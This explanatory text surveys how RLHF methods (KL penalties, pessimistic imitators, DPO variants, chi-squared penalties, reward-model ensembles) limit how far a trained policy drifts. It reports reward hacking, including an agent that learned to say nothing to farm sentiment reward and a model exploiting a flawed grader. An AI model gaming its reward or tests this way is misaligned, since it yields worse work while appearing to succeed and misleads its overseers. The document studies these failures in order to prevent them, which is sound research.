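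It is uncertain whether this proof applies to real models. Measuring simplicity by program length ignores running time, and a program that searches for the best possible actions may be short but impossible to run. A real network might assign almost no probability to behaviour that it cannot compute. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but they argue that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about systems that come closer to it. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

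### An agent that learned to say nothing

To test the argument in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had not been trained to follow instructions. In a conversation between a student and a teacher, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and the agent wrote the teacher's. Mixtral also served as the reference policy for the teacher's lines. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model judged the reply to be. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

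They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty but couldn't find a suitable weight. When the weight was low, the agent ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding enough strategy, and when it was high, the agent never learned anything. They therefore set a strict limit on the total KL divergence over the whole conversation, of either 10 or 20 nats, and built the agent so that it controlled how much to use on each token. They did three training runs with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward.

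With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Because empty turns use few tokens, the agent could fit many of them into a conversation and collect a reward for each. It also switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used most of that budget to move towards silence.

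GPT-3.5-turbo then compared the conversations and rated the agent's teaching better than plain Mixtral's in 15.3% of comparisons with the 10-nat budget and 11.3% with the 20-nat budget. The 20-nat agent won 17.7% of direct comparisons with the 10-nat agent. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the 20-nat agent more complex or unpredictable than Mixtral in only 4% of comparisons. Training had made the teacher worse and simpler, even though the agent never exceeded its KL budget.

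A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for an agent to switch completely to behaviour that the reference policy shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who remarks, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but further than that from the people whom the model imitates. This is a guess, because nobody counted such replies in the training text. Web pages may contain many blank dialogue templates, in which case Mixtral would have been imitating its data correctly.

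The experiment supports the first, second and fourth premises better than the third. Silence was simple, but not because it earned the most reward, and Cohen and colleagues say they haven't confirmed the link between high reward and simplicity. They also describe Mixtral and their training process as too weak to test the theory directly. The conference version (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) repeats that systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Since every budget in the experiment limited KL divergence, the results give no evidence on whether a different penalty would have prevented the silence.

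### Why the total budget matters

Cohen and colleagues found that longer conversations did not weaken the effect. They trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens, twice the previous length, with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence allowed per token, from about 0.08 to 0.04 nats for the 20-nat agent, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget.

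Most of the KL penalty comes from the agent's switch to empty turns. After a few empty turns, Mixtral also predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds almost nothing to the penalty. A longer conversation just has room for more empty turns after the switch.

The total KL divergence of a response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a small average per token can add up to a large total. At 0.02 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a total divergence of 20 nats. A model could switch completely to behaviour that the old model showed once in 485 million responses without exceeding that total. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total.

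### An imitator that asks for help

They propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people, leaving out those whose weight is too small compared with the models ranked above them. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose three plausible models give one action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0%, and the only other action 80%, 95% and 100%. The pessimistic imitator gives the first action 0% and the second 80%. With the remaining 20% probability, it asks a person what to do.

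If the set includes the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so an upper limit on the first also limits the second. With a low enough threshold for inclusion, the set contains the true model at every step with any desired probability below 1. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

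Nobody can yet run this imitator, because it involves the same impossible calculation over all programs as Solomonoff induction. Training several models and taking the lowest probability might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. The method may also ask for help often. They cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the requests must become rarer but need not stop. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, that sum would be finite, but the agent would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

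The approach also limits what a model can do. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another thought that people can judge results in more situations than they can predict behaviour, so they might rightly reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took some steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe, but not the best performance possible.

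### The case for the penalty

Despite these problems, a KL penalty does rule out responses to which the reference policy gives zero probability, because any policy that could produce one has an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved but not where it has gone. Moving 10% of the probability onto a response adds the same distance whether the response was common or impossible under the reference policy. They prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the reward become more probable, and these are the ones to avoid when the reward is flawed. This happens even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

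Language models compute their probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so in practice a KL penalty discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference model but doesn't rule them out. But if the KL divergence from the reference model on a prompt is at most 1.06 nats, a group of responses with a combined reference probability of one in a million cannot rise above 10%. A limit of 0.1 nats keeps such a group to about 1.2%. Whether that is low enough depends on how bad the responses are.

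The penalty also has a natural interpretation in Bayesian statistics, where one starts with a prior distribution and updates it on evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the reward-tilted policy π_tilt, which is therefore a posterior distribution. For each prompt, the training objective equals

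β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_tilt),

so maximising it means bringing the policy as close as possible to that posterior.

The penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward model, because without it the optimal policy gives the single highest-scoring response every time and loses all variety. With the penalty, the target is a distribution that keeps much of the old model's fluency and range. Korbak and colleagues call the loss of variety "distribution collapse" and point to cases in translation, summarisation and dialogue. They also note that an early version of the method, from 2017, was called "conservative fine-tuning".

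Under the same interpretation, a thousand observations would normally move the prior further than one would, but exp(r/β) doesn't account for the number of comparisons behind the reward. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, though they acknowledge that it may have errors a policy can exploit. They add that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β and doesn't yet explain why Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

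Another advantage of the KL divergence is that estimating it takes little compute. A developer samples responses from the new policy, computes each one's log-probability under both models, and averages the differences, or log-ratios. The individual log-ratios can also reveal some of what the average hides. In the one-in-a-million example, a tenth of the samples would have a log-ratio of 11.5, far above the average of 1.06.

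In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as trained with a KL penalty. The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have since dropped it, as have those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Experiments suggest why developers adopted the penalty and why some would want to drop it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained with a flawed automatic grader learned to exploit it in up to 49.8% of cases. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but mostly by preventing useful change too, since accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

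*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared policies trained with and without the KL penalty. The penalty made the policy much better when the reward model was an ordinary one, but worse when the reward model was designed to give low scores where the data were thin.

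## How does a pessimistic training objective limit the change?

A pessimistic objective makes a lack of evidence count against a response during training. Some methods do this by adding a term to the DPO loss that keeps the policy close to responses the data cover. χ²-preference optimization instead penalises the coverage coefficient, so turning a rare response into a common one incurs a large penalty. Both approaches are motivated by a weakness of DPO.

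### Why DPO can make preferred responses less likely

When labellers preferred response y_w to response y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The loss depends only on the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, and it falls as that ratio rises. It can therefore fall even when the preferred response loses half its probability, as long as the rejected one loses more than half.

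*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. The reference policy gives A and B 45% each and C 10%, and their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. The loss is lowest when B has zero probability, no matter how the probability is split between A and C. A policy that gives A and C 50% each therefore fits the data perfectly, but its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy.

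A larger β does not prevent this. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) explains that if labellers judge each pair only once, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when the preferred response is certain to win, which requires an infinite reward gap. DPO then pushes the rejected response's probability towards zero for any positive β, and β affects only how fast it gets there. If every response appears in only one pair and the policy can set each probability independently, the loss can get arbitrarily close to its minimum while the policy puts nearly all its probability on responses outside the data. Real training is close to this case, since most datasets have one or a few judgements per pair and the models have billions of parameters.

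Fisch and colleagues also show that training can reach such a policy. Their toy model draws every word independently from one list of probabilities. Suppose it starts with three equally likely words, "good", "bad" and "film", and labellers prefer "good film" to "bad film". Because both texts contain "film", DPO leaves that word's score (its log-probability before rescaling) unchanged, while raising the score of "good" and lowering that of "bad". Once those two scores have each moved by 3, "good film" is about 400 times as likely as "bad film". But the probability of "good film" has fallen from 11% to 4.5%, because the model now writes "good good" 90% of the time. The effect is stronger when the two responses are more alike.

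A fall in the preferred response's probability can be appropriate when both responses in a pair are poor, since a better policy would give neither. The problem is that the comparisons do not determine which other responses gain that probability.

### Adding a supervised term

In 2024, three groups arrived at nearly the same remedy: Liu and colleagues, Fisch and colleagues, and Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. They add a term that trains the policy to imitate responses from a baseline policy π_base:

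DPO loss + ηβ · E[−log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_base.

The number η sets the weight of the imitation. Training a model to imitate given text is called supervised fine-tuning, so this method is often called DPO+SFT. Fisch and colleagues use the reference policy as the baseline, while the experiments by Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses.

The justification starts with the reward. When comparisons are few, many reward functions explain the labellers' choices about equally well. A pessimistic method assumes the one under which the new policy gains least, so it looks for the policy that maximises

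min over r of { η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r) },

where L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the data. Suppose two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, but one gives a high score to a response nobody judged. The minimum excludes the flattering one if the policy favours that response. Subtracting the baseline's reward is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards for the same prompt.

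This objective is hard to train directly because it requires a search over reward functions for every policy. The three groups therefore reverse the order, first finding the best policy for each reward function and then choosing among the reward functions. The best policy is the reward-tilted one, whose reward minus penalty is β · log Z(x). Its probabilities also give the reward of any response as β · log(π/π_ref) + β · log Z(x). Substituting this expression for the baseline's reward cancels log Z(x) and leaves the imitation term plus a constant.

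If a policy can set every probability independently, multiplying the probabilities of all the compared responses by the same factor doesn't change the DPO loss, so only the imitation term determines their total probability. At the optimum, every uncompared response gets exactly the probability that the baseline gives it. With the reference policy as the baseline, C stays at 10% and A and B share the other 90%, which satisfies the first condition of a conservative update.

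With the preferred responses as the baseline, C drops to zero and A rises to 100%. That happens to be right here because C is the worst response, but no comparison showed this. If C had been the best response, the policy would have stopped producing it.

Liu and colleagues tested the second version on two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, with η = 0.005. The preferred responses in the training data kept a higher probability than under DPO. GPT-4 compared replies to 150 prompts for each model and favoured the combined loss over plain DPO 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. The margin of error with 150 comparisons is about 8 points, so neither result rules out a tie. Scores on MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10, were 0.10 and 0.23 points higher.

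Fisch and colleagues tested a related fix on summaries. They fit an ordinary reward model, then trained the policy so that its implied reward gaps matched the reward model's gaps, which are always finite. To see whether a misleading link between length and preference would harm the policy, they built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Their methods performed about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data.

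### What the convexity condition requires

Reversing the order is valid only under a condition on the set of candidate reward functions. The usual sufficient condition is convexity, meaning that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the new policy's shortfall against any policy the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

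Rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features meet the condition, and Cen and colleagues prove their guarantees for that case. Neural networks generally don't meet it, because averaging the outputs of two networks gives a function that a single network of the same size may be unable to compute.

The condition matters because a network can't set every response's probability independently. Training on the compared responses also changes the scores of others, and if one of those scores is wrongly high, the imitation term does little to keep that response's probability from rising. Suppose a response's probability rises from one in a million to 10%. The familiar responses keep 90% of their old probability, so the imitation term rises by only −log 0.9, or about 0.11 nats, before multiplying by its weight. The usual KL penalty, which measures divergence in the other direction, rises by 1.06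 nats.

### Penalising the coverage coefficient

Huang and colleagues penalise the shift in coverage itself. They start from the earlier result that a reward model with root-mean-square error ε on the old policy's responses has an average error of at most √C(π) · ε on the new policy's responses.

For any positive β, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

√C(π) · ε ≤ (β/2) · C(π) + ε²/(2β).

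So if we measure rewards relative to the reference policy's, the new policy's true average reward is at least

E_π[estimated reward] − (β/2) · C(π) − ε²/(2β).

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the estimated reward minus (β/2) · C(π) selects the policy with the highest guaranteed reward, as pessimism requires. The penalty is called a χ² penalty because Huang and colleagues define the χ² divergence as (C(π) − 1)/2. A KL penalty can't replace it, because the coverage coefficient can be large even when the KL divergence is small.

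### Turning the penalty into a training loss

Huang and colleagues' main method applies this penalty and, like DPO, does not use a separate reward model. They also analyse a version that fits a reward model and then optimises the policy with the penalty by reinforcement learning.

DPO depends on working backwards from a policy to the reward for which it is optimal. Let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Under a KL penalty, the reward is β · log z plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Under a χ² penalty, it is β · z plus such a constant, but only for responses with a probability above zero. The optimal policy under a χ² penalty can give a response zero probability, and the reward for that response could then be anything below some threshold.

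Huang and colleagues solve this by using both penalties. The logarithm from the KL penalty goes to minus infinity as z approaches zero, so no response ends up with zero probability. The reward becomes

r(x, y) = β · φ(z) + constant, where φ(z) = z + log z.

The function φ is called the link function, because it links probabilities to rewards. The new loss for a comparison is

−log σ(clip[β · φ(z_w) − β · φ(z_l)]),

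where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the clip limits the reward gap to between −2R and 2R. This is the whole change from DPO, and it takes about one line of code.

Because of the extra z, each further doubling of a response's probability requires a larger increase in reward. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability under DPO always requires an increase of 0.07 points. Under the new link, going from the old probability to twice that requires 0.17 points, and going from ten to twenty times the old probability requires 1.07.

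DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but clipping stops it from falling once the gap reaches 2R. The clipped loss still depends only on differences between compared responses, so in the three-response example, the policy that gives A and C 50% each can still reach the minimum if it makes B rare enough. In this example, the imitation term would have kept C's probability where it was. The χ² method is designed for a different failure, in which a reward model generalises wrongly from the compared responses to the others.

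### How far one response can rise

Under the combined penalty, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 1 + R/β. The proof is short. The ratios average to 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response has z ≤ 1 and therefore φ(z) ≤ 1. No response's reward is more than R above that one's, so the largest ratio satisfies

z_max + log z_max ≤ 1 + R/β.

Since z_max is at least 1, its logarithm isn't negative, so z_max is at most 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is 11, whereas a KL penalty alone gives a limit of exp(R/β), or about 22,000.

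In the earlier example, an error of 1.16 points was enough for the KL-penalised policy to raise the response's probability from one in a million to 10%. Under the combined penalty with the same β, the probability would rise to about ten in a million.

The limit applies even to excellent responses. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a response that the old model gives 0.1% of the time can rise to at most 1.1%, however many comparisons show that it is the best. The limit also applies to the response as a whole, whatever its length. An 11-fold increase in probability is only 2.4 nats, which averages 0.012 nats per token in a 200-token response.

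### An example with the wrong reward model

Huang and colleagues compare the methods on the earlier example with four replies, but with 10 comparisons instead of 1,000. The reference policy gives the decent reply 50% of the time, the common bad reply 40%, and each of the two rare replies 5%. The decent reply has a reward of 0.5, the excellent rare reply 1, and the other two 0. As before, the developer can't tell the rare replies apart.

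About one dataset in eight contains neither rare reply, so both possible reward functions fit it equally well and training may settle on the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies and the average reward they would have earned if training had settled on the right function.

| Policy | Decent reply | Rare reply that the reward model favours | Coverage coefficient | True reward, wrong model | True reward, right model |
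|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 17.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 62% | 17% | 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| χ² method, β = 0.1 | 72% | 26% | 2.4 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

With β = 0.1 and the wrong reward model, a model trained with DPO almost never gives the decent reply, although the data show that it is better than the common bad one. DPO can also make a preferred response less likely in this way, when the reward model extrapolates a higher score to a response outside the data. The χ² method makes the decent reply more likely than it was before training.

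DPO can still beat the reference policy in this small case, since a β of 0.5 brings its reward to 0.33. If the tie is equally likely to break either way, the two methods have the same average reward, about 0.5 with β = 0.1. The χ² method gives up much of the possible gain to avoid most of the possible loss. That trade looks better in real training, where a policy can search among many rare responses and tends to find those that the reward model overrates.

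To show that DPO can fail for every β, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which a common reply is slightly better than all the others, by log 2/(2 log n), or 0.05 for 1,000 comparisons. DPO needs a small β to give that reply consistently. But at β = 0.072, the wrong rare reply on the original prompt is already as likely as the decent one, and a smaller β makes it even more likely. At β = 0.072 or above, the policy gives the slightly better reply on the added prompt at most two-thirds of the time.

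The imitation term can't favour the right reward function over the wrong one in this example, because the reference policy gives both rare replies the same probability and swapping them leaves the term unchanged. The set of two candidate reward functions isn't convex, because their average isn't a candidate.

The shortfall proved for DPO, with or without the imitation term, is small. For a large enough β it is log 2/(16 log n), where n is the number of comparisons, which is about 0.006 at n = 1,000. But it shrinks so slowly that halving it from there takes a million comparisons. The χ² method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

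### A test on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared their method with DPO on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, on about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o then judged each model's summaries of 512 posts against those in a standard dataset. An epoch is one pass over the training data, and the margins are standard errors over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χ² method, win rate | DPO, win rate |
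|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The best results of the two methods are too close to tell which is better, but the χ² method's performance drops much less when β is too small or training goes on too long. This is useful when a developer has too few human judgements to find good settings. Even so, its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by more than 8 points between the second and fourth epochs.

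The experiment also departed from the method in the theorem. The ratio z can become large enough to make training unstable, so Huang and colleagues also tried a weaker link function, with z^(1/4) in place of z, and two weights for the logarithm. They chose among these four combinations for each β, while DPO had no matching choices to tune. Five of the six results in the table come from the weaker link. By the same argument as before, this link limits the ratio to (1 + R/β)⁴. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 194,000 instead of 21. The results therefore support a stronger penalty than KL, but they provide little evidence about the strict limit.

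### What the guarantee promises

Let J(π) be a policy's true average reward and π̂ the policy that the χ² method produces. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constant factors, the following holds for every comparison policy π* at once:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V·e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ)/n) + β · C(π*) + V²·e^(4R) · log(|Π|/δ)/(β·n).

Here |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and V is an upper limit on the difference between the rewards a policy implies for any two responses. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy under the combined penalty. The middle term is the error due to caution, which grows with β, and the last term is the error due to overoptimization, which shrinks as β grows.

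This is a single-policy guarantee because π* is the only policy whose coverage matters. With enough data and a suitable β, it therefore also limits how much worse the new model can be than the old one.

The best β depends on the coverage and true reward of the policies one hopes to match, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from the data. A default β proportional to 1/√n still guarantees a bound on the error, but that bound grows with C(π*) instead of its square root, so it is ten times as large when C(π*) is 100.

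The bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, R. Each additional point in R multiplies the first term by e², or about 7.4, and offsetting that takes about 55 times as many comparisons. This growth comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response that is 5 points worse than another wins 0.7% of comparisons and one that is 6 points worse wins 0.2%, so distinguishing the two gaps takes hundreds of judgements.

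The bound is far too loose to certify an update to a real network. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent so many policies that log|Π| is about 11 billion. With 93,000 comparisons, the square root alone is about 345 even when C is 1, while the rewards might range from 0 to 1. The theorem shows how errors depend on coverage but can't usefully predict their size.

Pessimism about responses also does not protect against errors on prompts that are missing from the data. Liu and colleagues extend their guarantee to new prompts by multiplying the error by the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If a topic makes up 1% of the training prompts and all of the new ones, that factor can be 100. The factor is infinite if the topic never appeared in training.

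Finally, the guarantee assumes that every response has a single hidden reward. Pooled judgements can violate this assumption. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, and no set of rewards can reproduce these results. In such cases, a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

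Huang and colleagues prove that data covering such a policy well aren't enough to find it. For any method, there is a case in which the expected shortfall stays above a fixed amount, however many comparisons the developer collects. To know that nothing beats a policy, the developer also needs data on the policies that might beat it. Huang and colleagues propose an iterative version of their method for this setting, but its guarantee requires that, for any policy, the data cover a policy that does nearly as well against it as any other.

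## Can uncertainty about the reward hold the policy back?

Uncertainty about the reward can hold a policy back, but only if the estimated uncertainty grows as responses become less like those in the data. Methods based on uncertainty lower a response's score when the reward model may be wrong about it, so a well-supported response can still become much more likely. The χ² penalty instead limits how much more likely any response can become, however strong the evidence for it.

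### A lower estimate from the features of the data

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) derives a low estimate for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The reward is r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the response and θ holds their unknown weights. For a language model, φ(x, y) could be the inputs to its last layer.

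Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives estimated weights θ̂. Their precision depends on how the features differed within the compared pairs, which the following matrix records:

Σ = average over comparisons of (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))ᵀ.

Let u be the difference between a response's features and those of a typical response. With high probability, the response's true reward, measured relative to the typical one, is at least

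θ̂ · u − f · √(uᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹u).

The number f is the allowance for error in the weights, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n comparisons. The small number κ keeps the inverse finite and can shrink as 1/n. Zhu and colleagues score a whole policy by putting its average features into the same formula, then choose the policy whose low estimate is highest.

Suppose there are two features, a reply's accuracy and whether it contains a table. In every comparison, one reply was more accurate by one unit and neither had a table. Σ then has a 1 for accuracy and zeros elsewhere. With f = 0.2 and κ = 0.01, the penalties are

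- one unit more accurate than the typical reply: 0.2/√1.01 ≈ 0.2;
- a table added to the typical reply: 0.2/√0.01 = 2.

If the fitted weights are 1 for accuracy and 1.5 for a table, the reward model gives the reply with the table a higher score. But that reply's low estimate is −0.5, against 0.8 for the more accurate reply, so the pessimistic method chooses the more accurate one. A hundred times as many comparisons of the same kind would reduce f to 0.02 and κ to 0.0001. The penalty for accuracy would fall to 0.02, but the penalty for the table would stay at 2.

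This penalty can replace counting how often each reply appears. A reply that nobody has judged gets a small penalty if it differs from the typical reply only in ways that the comparisons covered. Subtracting the typical reply also avoids large penalties for features that every reply shares. If every reply is in English, for example, the comparisons give no information about the weight of that feature, and without the subtraction every reply would incur a large penalty for it.

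Zhu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee, with coverage measured in features. They also give an example with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n. In the same example, the pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n.

The proof assumes that the features are fixed and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. A neural reward model usually learns its features during training, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be directly usable with such models.

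### Ensembles of reward models

A common substitute is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. They should give similar scores where the data settle the matter and may differ elsewhere. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

- the mean;
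- the worst case, which is the lowest score;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

Suppose three models score a response 2, 2 and −1. The mean is 1 and the worst case is −1. The variance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, so the last rule gives 0 when λ = 0.5. If all three models score another response 0.9, it ranks below the first response by the mean but above it under the other two rules.

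The reward models need a common zero point before their scores can be compared. Comparisons fix only the differences between rewards, so one model could score every response to a prompt 10 points higher than the others do and never supply the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, corrected for this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

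Coste and colleagues tested the rules with the same kind of design that Gao and colleagues used, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In one version they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Their main results used ensembles of five reward models with 44 million parameters each.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule overoptimized when labels were noisy. With PPO, the worst-case and variance rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

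### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. Yet when scoring the same 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

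Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one. For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model without that training also rated the ensembles higher. The rule for combining the members' scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

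Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their reward models made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. The reward models all gave higher scores to these habits, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

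Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, all the models may overrate very long answers in the same way. If three models each give such an answer a score of 2, the mean and minimum are both 2 and the variance is 0, even if the true reward is −1.

Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers reward models that are independent draws from the same training procedure. As the ensemble grows, training on its mean reward gives results closer to those of training on the procedure's average reward, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n for n models. If the models' independent errors have a standard deviation of 1, averaging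 25 models reduces it to 0.2, but an error of 1 that all 25 share remains 1. The paper's experiments test other parts of the theory, not ensembles.

Reducing the compute an ensemble needs can also reduce its diversity. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one network that had three output layers. It reached a similar gold score with PPO and needed less training. But models that share nearly all their weights are likely to share many errors, and a gold model related to the proxies may not reveal them.

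### One formula for the three rules

An ensemble gives a rough picture of the rewards a response might deserve. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the full distribution p(r | x, y) of those possible rewards. They imagine an opponent who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q but must pay β for each nat of KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

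min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This formula gives all three ensemble rules. When β is very large, the opponent can't change the probabilities, so the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the opponent can put all the probability on the lowest reward, which gives the worst case. If p is a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ = 1/(2β).

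The table applies both versions to the scores 2, 2 and −1.

| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.89 | −9.00 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a reward far below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the rest of the distribution's shape. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% of the true value with five models. When estimating the variance, they divide by one less than the number of models, which would raise it here from 2 to 3.

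Hahami and colleagues propose setting λ from the β in the policy's KL penalty, so that developers no longer have to tune λ. This is a simplification, because the penalty on the opponent and the penalty on the policy have different purposes. In one PPO experiment, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1, and adding a KL weight of 0.01 slightly reduced the remaining disagreement. With that KL weight, the proposed rule would have set λ to 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for poor estimates of uncertainty, but they report no experiments comparing the two choices.

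Pessimism also doesn't follow from Bayesian reasoning alone. Extending the Bayesian view of the KL penalty to uncertain rewards flips the signs in the formula, giving β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]. At β = 1, the disputed response then scores 1.62, above its mean of 1. One would choose the lower, pessimistic score to guard against errors that training would exploit.

### Predicting a range of scores

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one to predict several quantiles of a response's score. They use the median as the reward and the width of a range around it as the uncertainty. They adjust the ranges on held-out examples so that at least 90% of true scores fall inside, if new examples resemble the held-out ones.

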